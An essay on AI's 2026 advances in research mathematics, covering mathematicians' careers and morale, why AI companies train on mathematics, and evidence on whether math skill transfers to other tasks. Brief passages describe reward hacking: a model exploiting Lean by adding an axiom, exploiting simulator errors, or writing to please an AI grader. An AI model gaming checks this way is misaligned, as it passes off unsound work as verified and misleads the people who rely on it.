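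The survey probably understates the present mood, because almost all the replies arrived before OpenAI's October release and all of them arrived before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But "less likely to stay" might mean a drop in likelihood from 90 per cent to 85, and people often remain in careers they have thought about leaving.

### Tasks, and the problems behind them

AI now does some of mathematicians' tasks. According to Radar Digital, among respondents who described how they use it, 85 per cent search the literature with it, 68 per cent look for mistakes, 54 per cent prove particular results and 13 per cent have generated complete proofs. One wrote that proving a lemma, a small step in a larger argument, might once have taken a few days and now takes an hour. But another tried a model on a lemma, got a faulty proof and called the exercise "a complete and utter waste of time and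 money".

Many respondents welcome this help. They get stuck less often and spend more time on the overall shape of an argument. But djbinder points out that a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it, so nobody needs the same open problem solved twice, whereas a translator whose machine has translated one contract can still translate the next. One respondent watched collaborators' papers become unpublishable because of AI results announced at the same time. One of those results was OpenAI's non-sofic group, which also gave Kun and Thom a new paper to write.

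Tao (2026) argues that good mathematical problems are scarce, because very few are within reach and also teach something when solved. New problems are easy to invent, since anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, so he compares the shortage to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by sea. AI companies are now using up the good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them, and supervisors have traditionally given those problems to students.

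### Jobs and entry to the profession

The evidence on jobs consists almost entirely of expectations. Two examples show how a job might disappear, though neither documents an actual loss. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

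Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), both of MIT, give reasons in *Mathematics of the Future* to expect demand for mathematicians to last. They point out that universities employ mathematicians to teach as well as to prove theorems, and that universities change slowly. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of positions specifically for mathematics, and a university generally can't spend that money on anything else. Mathematicians who leave academia have historically found good work elsewhere. These are sound reasons to expect current professors to keep their posts, but they are less reassuring for postdocs, whose jobs are temporary and mainly for research.

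Some prominent mathematicians have left universities for AI companies, but they weren't displaced in the ordinary sense. Tsimerman chose to join OpenAI's safety team when his new Fields Medal could have secured him almost any post in mathematics. He announced the move at a July press conference for that summer's prizewinners, and told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to steer people into AI safety. Alpöge, at Anthropic, has had more influence on mathematics than most professors. Because AI companies can recruit mathematicians so easily, the field may be short of senior people when it most needs them.

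Doctoral admissions would be a better test of whether newcomers can still enter the field, but so far they reveal little about AI's effect. Some American universities cut PhD places in 2025, after the federal government had cut research funding and before any model could do research-level mathematics. Most students who started in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, and departments had chosen them by the time the unit distance result appeared in May. AI's 2026 results therefore can't explain much of any fall in that year's intake. The current round of applications is the first that could show a clear effect, and even then it will be hard to separate AI's effect from that of funding cuts. It would help to compare mathematics with a field that depends on the same federal money but has not had comparable AI results.

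In October, as the autumn deadlines approached, Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians discuss AI, ran a week of posts for people considering a doctorate. In one, an anonymous PhD student asked who would become the new mathematicians of "Math 2.0", Tao's name for a reformed version of the subject. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, replied on the site in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), urging his tenured colleagues in particular to read the student's post, since many students think the same way.

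Entry to the profession also depends on apprenticeship, which has already begun to change. Students traditionally learned research by solving a manageable problem under an expert's supervision. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do them easily, but the respondent urged supervisors to give such projects to students anyway. But DeepTech reports that one supervisor told a student with a question to ask AI instead, and that several professors sent another respondent AI-generated proofs to check. That respondent found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker".

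### Standing and purpose

Mathematicians' loss of standing is easier to document than their loss of jobs, because they can report it as soon as they feel it. Howlett writes that a few months before the July congress, any one of that summer's results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. By the time Tao spoke there, AI had produced several of them, and he told his audience that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

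Tao explained in his lecture why the crisis extends to people whose jobs are safe. Mathematicians do research for many reasons, including to solve problems, to understand the world and to belong to a community. For a long time, solving a hard problem usually served the other aims too, so they didn't have to choose. AI separates these aims, because a company can now obtain a solution without anyone understanding it. Tao warned in July that a major result which no human could explain was "very, very close". The Riemann hypothesis was such a result for at least a while in November.

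Some of the survey's respondents describe this as grief. One had spent countless hours on papers before AI could help, and felt that the models had devalued them. Another compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but people who cross it have never touched the rock in the valley and don't know why the bridge had to stand there. According to DeepTech, Dora Woodruff told Scientific American about a young colleague who felt useless. Bessis, who left academic mathematics years ago and has long expected AI to transform it, is nostalgic for a way of life that he thinks might soon disappear.

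Not everyone feels this way. One respondent did not mind losing the race to prove new theorems, because "I just wanted to know". Another expected the decline of publishing to end an unhealthy culture of producing as many papers as possible. When Brandenberger and colleagues asked what people liked about mathematics, solving problems came third, behind understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. AI need not take away either of those, although several respondents said they had reached their understanding by struggling with problems, which they now do less.

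### How mathematics could stall while machines improve

At the OpenAI meeting in August, Sébastien Bubeck asked Litt to describe a future everyone would like to avoid. In the talk, published in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), Litt assumes that AI becomes robustly superhuman and describes a scenario in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. He says it is "not a prediction" and calls himself an optimist.

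Litt plotted the number of combinatorics papers posted each week to arXiv, where mathematicians share papers before publication, and found a steep recent rise by the summer of 2026. Other branches showed a similar but smaller rise. On MathOverflow, where researchers answer one another's questions, activity had been falling for some time as people moved to other sites, and it fell further from the start of 2025. Litt attributes much of the later drop to AI. Both questions and answers declined, so mathematicians did not simply use the time they saved on easy questions to answer hard ones. He also noticed that three groups had found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, at least two of them with AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic kept reproducing each other's results.

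In Litt's 2027, universities still reward people for publishing papers and settling conjectures, although AI has made both easy. The best way to get ahead is to treat AI as a slot machine, repeatedly asking it to choose conjectures, prove them and check the work, and collecting several short papers a day. Hardly anyone reads these papers, even the people named as authors. Discussing unfinished work also becomes dangerous, because a rival who hears a few key ideas can use a model to reconstruct the whole paper and publish first.

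By 2028 software cheaply translates ordinary proofs into Lean, and mathematicians find and repair many old errors. They can now trust the statements in earlier papers, but they find the ideas harder to trust, because the formal version sometimes differs from the English one in ways readers don't notice. From 2029 models propose theories and conjectures as well as proofs. People direct computing power towards questions that interest them, much as scientists run a laboratory. Litt asks who would then engage with the results or train the next generation.

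Some of these changes came early. One survey respondent's research group had agreed to work on a problem without relying on AI. After they presented it to a visiting graduate student, the student sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they no longer list open problems or future directions at the end of a paper. Dave Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". The cheap translation into Lean that Litt placed in 2028 was already changing mathematics by November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly series *Transformation*. That autumn, a team of four used AI to write millions of lines of Lean and complete the first computer-checked proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved on paper two decades earlier.

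A small stall of this kind has already happened in mathematics without AI. Early in his career William Thurston, who later won a Fields Medal, quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but he was less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians concluded that there was little left for them to do, and the field emptied. Thurston wrote in 1994 that he had thought people wanted answers, when they also wanted "personal understanding". AI could have the same effect on many subjects at once.

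### Proposals for reform

Litt's story depends on universities continuing to reward papers after they stop being a sign of skill, so most reformers start with how the profession judges people. Bessis says theorems used to be a good measure because solving a big conjecture usually required a new concept, and the proof showed that its author had one. Mathematicians could therefore reward theorems, which are easy to judge, and get concepts as well. Bessis built his own reputation on settling a classical problem, but thinks the definitions that made the solution possible were the better work. Now that a model can settle a conjecture without leaving behind any idea that people can use, rewarding theorems no longer ensures that mathematicians get new concepts.

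Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees and graduate programmes to look for direct evidence of understanding by relying more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. A candidate would then gain little from a paper they couldn't explain. Assessing people this way would take committees much longer than comparing lists of publications. Departments would also have to adopt the change together, since a student trained for the new system may still apply to places that use the old one.

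Professional bodies have moved in the same direction. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which came out of a conference in September 2025, lists five characteristic values of mathematical research and the threats AI poses to each, then makes recommendations to individuals, mathematical organisations, policymakers and AI companies. In September 2026 more than twenty Fields medallists, including Tao and Peter Scholze, published a sharper declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It warned companies not to treat unsolved problems merely as benchmarks and gathered more than 7,200 signatures within days. In November the German Mathematical Society called for immediate action to create new conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure to prove themselves.

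These declarations are not binding, and the objections behind them are hard to turn into a demand. For example, when the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, it complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to the self-taught Ramanujan. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better and that human understanding should stay at the centre of the subject, but does not accept that it is wrong to produce theorems nobody asked for.

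Others look for new kinds of work for mathematicians instead of defending the work they do now. Bubeck has described several possible futures, including one that resembles software engineering and would employ many people on large projects, and one that resembles museum curation and might need very few. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, in which machines supply answers and people work out the reasons and choose the next questions. Sahai argues that the world will need many more mathematicians, and Etingof and Gerovitch cite him when they name AI safety as a promising source of jobs.

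Senior mathematicians most often suggest that young mathematicians take up "proof digestion", which means helping the community understand a proof after a computer has verified it, such as by giving talks and writing surveys and textbooks. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task, and more than half said they would not, according to DeepTech. Some respondents doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of people to explain machines' proofs, and expected AI to take over the explaining too.

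Money for the transition is modest. In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million to run workshops, check AI-assisted results and agree on standards. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

### What mathematicians have lost so far

By the end of the autumn, there was no reasonable doubt that AI had taken over some of mathematicians' tasks, including the one they valued most. Many young mathematicians have also lost some of their motivation and sense of purpose. We can't tell from the survey how many, but it is direct evidence of the loss. Proving a theorem also now does less for a mathematician's career, which affects people whether or not they mind the change.

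A shortage of jobs is still only a forecast. Students are losing the small problems and open conversations through which they used to learn, but nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced the number who enter the profession. In spring 2027, departments will make their first admissions and hiring decisions since seeing the results of autumn 2026. For now, premise 1 is true of mathematicians' tasks and partly true of their standing, but mathematics does not prove that AI destroys expert jobs.

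## Why AI companies work on mathematics

Sutherland is about half right about the companies' motive. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said they expect mathematical ability to be useful in other fields, and some treat mathematics as a stand-in for reasoning in general. But they also repeatedly give a more practical reason, that mathematical answers are easy to check. Answers in many other demanding subjects are not, so the companies' choice of mathematics is weaker evidence about those subjects than Sutherland's remark suggests.

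### What the companies have said

Sébastien Bubeck's account is closest to Sutherland's reading. In the April 2026 OpenAI podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he called mathematics "the perfect benchmark", because everybody agrees on what a question means and, below research level, on whether an answer is correct. He also considered it useful for training, because a model that learns to prove theorems has to learn to correct itself. A proof can take days or weeks of thought, and one mistake ruins everything that depends on it. He said OpenAI was "hoping" that self-correction would carry over to other subjects, and pointed out that people study mathematics for the same reason.

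Sutherland's word "proxy" covers both of Bubeck's uses of mathematics, as a benchmark and as training. Mathematics is a good benchmark only if models that do well at it also tend to do well at other work, whatever the cause. It is good training only if practice at mathematics itself causes a model to improve at other work.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave similar reasons in March 2026 in a public conversation with Terence Tao, which the company posted as *Event Replay* (2026). Chen said the company had run out of good tests written by people, so "doing science is the eval [evaluation] now." He hoped the same reasoning would lead to breakthroughs in biology, where it is harder to say what counts as a breakthrough. When OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result in May, it called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" and wrote that the same abilities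 would be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. This partly supports Sutherland's claim, but the list includes only scientific and technical fields, whereas he spoke of almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence.

Google DeepMind has worked on mathematics for longer. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of science, told Quanta Magazine that the company had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls mathematics "the perfect test bed" for the intuition and reasoning of AI systems, which is the proxy argument again. But he also says his team looks for "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose removal would allow many later discoveries. Mathematics qualifies because so much science and technology rests on it. Kohli and Rives (2025), in *Accelerating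 discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, make the same case by calling it "the foundational language of the universe". A company could want better mathematics for this reason even if proving theorems were unlike any other work, just as it could want protein structures.

Anthropic has said less about why it works on mathematics. Tom Brown, one of its founders, said in September 2026 that many aspects of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics", and that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields, according to Axios. On this view, a model that had mastered mathematics would still need the engineering. Brown was speaking at a summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where he also held a public conversation with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (IANS, 2026). He had good reason to make the technology sound important. In August,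 Anthropic had presented its work on the Riemann hypothesis more casually, as the result of an "unreasonable challenge" that a staff member gave Claude.

Some start-ups, including Harmonic and Axiom Math, concentrate on mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested because people think the key to general intelligence is combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Avigad is an outsider generalizing about a whole industry, but if he is right, these companies value mathematics more for the precision that current AI lacks than for its resemblance to other intellectual work.

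### Answers that a program can check

The main alternative to Sutherland's explanation is that mathematics is easy to train AI on. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli gives the example of multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The best method since 1969 needed 49 multiplications, and DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. Anyone can tell which method is better by counting the multiplications, without relying on people's preferences.

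Companies exploit this advantage through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute the score by checking the answer. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder on dividing 7^100 by 5, which is 1. One common version of the training goes like this:

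1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. Three solutions end in 1 and score one point each. The other five score zero.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score, 0.375, from each result, which leaves the three correct solutions with +0.625 and the five wrong ones with −0.375.
4. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, so that the words and symbols in the correct solutions become more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.
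5. The model moves on to another problem, and the cycle repeats many thousands or millions of times.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. One good method uses the fact that 7^4, or 2,401, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Since 7^100 is the product of 25 copies of 7^4, it also leaves 1. Attempts that use this shortcut succeed more often than attempts to multiply everything out, so training makes the shortcut more common. But there are only five possible remainders, so a blind guess will be right about one time in five, and the program gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound argument.

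Formal proof removes most of that problem, because Lean checks every step. DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which Kohli describes in his essay. People had written too few Lean proofs for a model to learn from, so the team adapted a Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, since Lean could still check its proof. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every one that Lean accepted. It worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it also practised on its own variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal performance.

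Easier variations help because a model learns nothing in step 4 from a problem that it always fails. If all eight attempts score zero, the average is also zero and no attempt scores above it. Mathematics is well suited to this kind of training because trainers can easily produce new problems of any difficulty. Mistakes also do less damage than in other fields. Tao pointed out in his conversation with Chen that a failed proof does almost no harm, unlike a collapsed bridge or a surgeon's slip.

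A history essay is much harder to fit into the loop. A program can check the dates and whether a quoted document exists, but it can't establish whether the essay explains the French Revolution well. Historians would have to judge that, and they are slow and often disagree. At 20 minutes an essay, one historian would need nearly 1,600 years of full-time work to mark eight attempts at each of a million questions. Kohli accepts that people can do the checking, but says it depends on how many answers they can assess and how accurately. A company can have another AI model do the marking, but then the first model may learn to write whatever the second one scores highly.

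Drug trials have the opposite difficulty. Most people can agree beforehand on what would count as success, such as fewer deaths among the patients who took the drug. But a trial can take years and involve thousands of people, and nobody can ethically run eight million of them to train a model. A computer simulation of the body would be faster, but Tao warned that a model trained against a simulation can learn to exploit its errors. In weather forecasting, he said, a model might learn a quirk of the simulation that has nothing to do with real weather. A model might also exploit Lean, by adding an axiom that makes its proof go through.

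Teamwork is another example. Chen said OpenAI wanted agents that check in with people and change direction as a colleague would, but that reinforcement learning is much harder when the goal is collaboration.

Ease of checking doesn't explain everything. According to OpenAI, the model that settled the unit distance problem was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the company's Olympiad team also chose general techniques over specialised tools, and presents the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify. An Olympiad proof in ordinary English is harder to check than a numerical answer. Still, a general-purpose model's training may have included many checkable problems, including mathematical ones. OpenAI's account weakens the view that success depends on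 having an automatic checker for the task itself, but it doesn't show how much the model's success depended on training on easier tasks that had one.

### Publicity and its critics

Mathematical results also make good publicity. Anyone can understand that a machine solved a problem experts had failed to solve for 80 years, even though few people can follow a proof about unit distances. After DeepMind's Olympiad result in 2024, OODAloop's *Google’s DeepMind says its AI can tackle math olympiad problems* described mathematics as "a key proof point" in an industry whose products are otherwise hard to compare. The Washington Post says AI companies' promises about scientific discovery served as marketing.

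Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, has made this criticism for more than five years in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. In *News, rumors, gossip*, from August 2026, he complains that the great majority of news coverage of AI and mathematics has been "strictly aligned with industry messaging". That February, introducing a guest post by Kolda in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, he argued that Olympiad medals and other benchmark results had won favourable publicity for exaggerated predictions about AI in general. He welcomed First Proof's ten questions as a test the industry had not sponsored.

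Later events partly support Harris's charge of exaggeration. Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician who contributed one of the questions, reports that the organisers' own tests of two publicly available systems produced solutions to only two of the ten. The larger totals came from the companies and other teams. OpenAI acknowledged "limited human supervision" and said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, although the rules did not allow mathematical help from people. A company that chooses the problems, runs the model and announces the results has many chances to make the model look better than it is. By the autumn, though, AI had solved problems far harder than First Proof's, and anyone with a computer could check the formal proofs. Harris's charge is now much weaker as a criticism of what AI can do in mathematics, but it still applies to claims that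 success in mathematics will carry over to everything else.

Marco Gualtieri, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suspects that AI companies have a larger commercial purpose. In *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), a letter to his colleagues, he argues that mathematics attracts these companies because of its reputation for "unassailable precision and verifiable correctness" and the power it gives people in areas such as cryptography, weapons and finance. The reputation could be valuable well outside mathematics. A law firm that hears that a model has proved a famous theorem might trust it with a contract, where no program will check its work.

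Gualtieri calls the technology a "remarkable new tool", but he objects to companies that want to sell "science-as-a-service" by subscription and take over research that used to be public. If that is their plan, they need customers in every science, and mathematics is where they show those customers what the technology can do. This is largely a hostile version of Sutherland's reading, since in both the companies care about mathematics mainly because of what it might let them do elsewhere.

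Some evidence counts against publicity as the main motive. DeepMind started working on mathematics in 2018, and in 2020 OpenAI introduced a theorem-proving program called GPT-f, which VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims AI has aided new discoveries and insights in mathematics* mentions. Few people outside the field would have noticed either effort. Scientific prestige also doesn't always satisfy the people who pay for it. AlphaFold had won a Nobel Prize, but Harris's August post quotes a Financial Times report that DeepMind's decision to make it freely available caused tension inside Google, because the project had earned little money for its cost.

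### Mathematicians on the staff, and AI that improves AI

A commenter on Harris's post, who apparently works at Google, also said it was a common misconception that companies pursue mathematics as a "marketing gimmick". According to the commenter, Google employs many people with mathematical backgrounds who like to try problems on its products for fun and were at first overexcited by the results. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits what is known about the people involved. Bubeck was a professor at Princeton, Levent Alpöge is a number theorist, and Anthropic's first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis began with one employee's challenge.

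Success in mathematics also helps AI companies recruit mathematicians. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation algorithm. He had already spent more than 40 hours on it without AI. He then worked with ChatGPT for about 12 hours over three evenings, checking every attempt and keeping the parts that worked, until he had the answer. Within months he had joined OpenAI. Recruits like Ryu know which problems are worth trying and can recognise a good answer, so a company that starts with mathematics will tend to do more of it, whether or not mathematics is a good guide to other fields.

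Ryu's problem was also useful to his new employer, because fast optimisation algorithms are central to training neural networks. Better matrix multiplication is useful too, because AI models spend much of their time multiplying grids of numbers. Chen told Tao that OpenAI's "inner core goal" was to use AI to develop stronger AI, which would then do better mathematics and build an even stronger model. Badly designed experiments in AI research waste a lot of expensive computing time, so he regarded mathematics and physics as safe places to improve a model's reasoning first. In its May announcement, OpenAI also said it expected AI to take a serious part in creative research, "and most importantly AI research itself".

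This motive also treats mathematics as a proxy, but for a narrower range of work than Sutherland's does. OpenAI would have good reason to pursue mathematics even if progress carried over only to machine learning, and the people most directly affected would then be the company's own researchers. Even that transfer is uncertain. Chen said that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would clearly be a breakthrough, but that he wouldn't know how to verify a model's claim to the next breakthrough in machine learning, because the field is so empirical and a result's importance often becomes clear only with time.

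### Why the motive matters

AI's success in mathematics is stronger evidence about other professions if companies chose the subject as a fair sample of hard thinking than if they chose it because a program can mark the answers. In the second case, AI is more likely to succeed in mathematics but not in other professions. Both explanations can be true, and Bubeck gave both in the same conversation. A company testing its models would want a subject that is difficult but easy to mark, and mathematics is about the best available.

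The publicity explanation offers other professions limited reassurance. If companies gave mathematics extra staff and computing power because theorems make headlines, then part of AI's lead there comes from that extra effort, which they could redirect to economics or chemistry once the headlines stopped. Bubeck says that OpenAI's training methods aren't special to mathematics, and that progress looks faster there partly because it is easy to see. If so, models may already be better at some other kinds of work than anyone has measured.

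AI companies have not always been confident that mathematics is a good proxy for other fields, and their confidence would not make it one. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said that AI is advancing rapidly in coding and mathematics but that the natural sciences are harder, partly because a scientist has to come up with the question first, as Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports. Mathematicians have to do this too. Kolda says her main responsibility as an applied mathematician is to turn other people's vague problems into precise ones. Training that starts with a precise problem leaves out that work. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. On either view, companies can easily train on only part of mathematics, and they are using that part as a stand-in for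 the rest of the subject as well as for other fields.

People have also been wrong about what success in mathematics would mean. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just another benchmark. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, after models had reached gold-medal level, Patel said that Sanderson had been right. The medal had seemed a good proxy for general ability because a teenager who can win one can usually learn many other difficult things. Researchers have to test models on work other than mathematics to find out whether the same is true of them.

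## Whether skill at mathematics predicts skill at other intellectual work

Mathematics is a good benchmark for other intellectual work if skill at the two is correlated, and good training for it if practice at mathematics improves skill at the other work (transfer). Sutherland's argument depends only on correlation, because progress in mathematics can be a warning of progress elsewhere without causing it. Transfer affects how widely the warning applies. If transfer is strong, a company that trains a model on mathematics also improves it at work for which nobody has collected training material. Otherwise, AI becomes good at a profession's work only once a company has trained for it.

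### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same one. A rank correlation ignores the scores and compares only the order in which two tests place the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties,

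ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. Suppose five models finish first to fifth in mathematics. In coding, the winner drops to third, the next two each move up a place, and the last two stay where they were. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. That is close to Epoch's figure for different categories, so a model's place in mathematics is a fair guide to its place elsewhere.

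Five is also the smallest number of shared models that Epoch accepted for a pair of benchmarks. If the models' order on one test were random, five models would still show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. The median of many pairs is more reliable than any one of them, but Epoch acknowledges that some benchmarks have results from models released years apart, in one case from 2019 to 2025. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, so their scores on any two tests will be correlated, even if the tests measure unrelated skills.

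Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He took 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 90 per cent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model stood above or below the line. One component still captured 77 per cent of the remaining variance, so a model that was unusually good for its date on one test was usually good for its date on the others. In people, the equivalent "general factor", which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

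Model size may explain some of the remaining correlation. Companies release small and large models side by side, and the large ones are better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a proxy for the number of parameters in a model. If so, the correlation is good evidence about what larger models will do, but it does little to show that mathematical skill in particular carries over to other work.

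Mathematics also behaves like more than one skill in Krakauer's data. GSM8K, made up of school word problems, and MATH, made up of competition problems, are the two mathematical benchmarks among his five. After he removed the time trend, MATH had a correlation of 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but GSM8K's correlation with GPQA Diamond was only 0.47. GSM8K correlated more strongly with a test of short programming tasks. So whether skill at mathematics predicts skill at science depends on the kind of mathematics, and none of these tests resembles the research problems of 2026.

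Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It explained 79 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks up to early 2023, 92 per cent over the following year, 80 per cent in mid-2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He takes the fall as a sign that models are specialising. But the 64 per cent figure comes from four models and the 79 per cent figure from three, and when he adds models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the share never drops below 90 per cent. He calls conclusions from such small samples provisional, and the fall is at most weak evidence of specialisation.

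Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides further evidence of specialisation, using more benchmarks. Its first component accounts for about half of the variance. The second separates models that do relatively well on "agentic" tests, in which a model works through a long task on a computer, from those that do relatively well on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic's models of 2024 and 2025 were strong agents but unexceptional at advanced mathematics, while GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The second component was only borderline distinguishable from statistical noise, though it matched what people knew of Anthropic's priorities.

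The essay offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and companies work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. According to the essay, Claude's lopsided profile is slight evidence for the contingent one. Claude has since proved famous theorems, but this could be either because its general ability rose or because Anthropic put more work into mathematics. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers have to train a model on one subject and see how its performance on others changes.

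### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. Qwen3-14B is an open model with 14 billion adjustable numbers (parameters). One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. The researchers then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and health-care exam questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning.

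Their Transferability Index compares gains outside mathematics with gains in it. For each test they divide the change in score by the starting score, and then average within each group:

Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 would mean that the model improved as much elsewhere as in mathematics, and a negative index means that it got worse elsewhere. These are the results for tasks that need little reasoning:

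| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 (+182%) | 1.7 (−83%) |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 (+9%) | 38.2 (−44%) |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 (+1%) | 42.3 (−39%) |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 40.7 (+14%) | 2.3 (−94%) |
| Average relative gain | | +51.6% | −64.8% |
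| Average relative gain in mathematics | | +175.9% | +157.0% |
| Index | | +29 | −41 |

Most of the +29 comes from CoQA. The untrained model scored only 10 on it, so a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182 per cent, while a rise of 6 points on MC-TACO counts as 9 per cent. Without CoQA, the index is about +5. The index for imitation is still about −37 without CoQA, so the harm from imitation is real either way.

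The results for other reasoning have the same weakness. The reinforcement-learning model's four scores average 51.0, up from 30.2 before training. (The paper prints an average of 60.0, which does not match its scores.) The index is about +84, but it falls to +15 without ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored 10.7 and the trained one 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3 for the same untrained model. The original score of 10.7 therefore probably had more to do with how the test was run, such as the form of answer it accepted, than with an inability to plan.

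These corrections leave a more modest finding, that reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm and some good in other areas, while imitation did a lot of harm. To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues asked the models to write a resignation email to a boss, and compared each reply with what the untrained model would have been likely to write. In the reinforcement-learning model's reply, 14 tokens had shifted in rank. In the imitation model's reply, 158 had, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. Their explanation is that imitation taught the model the style of mathematical reasoning as well as the method, and the model used that style outside mathematics too.

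Training a model to imitate worked solutions in mathematics does not always damage its other reasoning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that short solutions often did, but that a 32-billion-parameter model improved after copying just 817 long ones in which the solver checks its own work. Relative to its starting scores, it gained 10 per cent on GPQA, a science test, and 12 per cent on a test of logic. It also began to write longer answers on other subjects. The examples probably taught it to think for longer before answering, since so few can't have taught it much science.

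### Later experiments

Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment in October 2026 with problems from the same collection, and added Google's Gemma-3-12B. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on several tests. Qwen improved at planning and at common sense about time but got worse at using software tools, while Gemma did the reverse. The index for Qwen's new scores on the four tests in the table above is about +125, or about −1 without CoQA.

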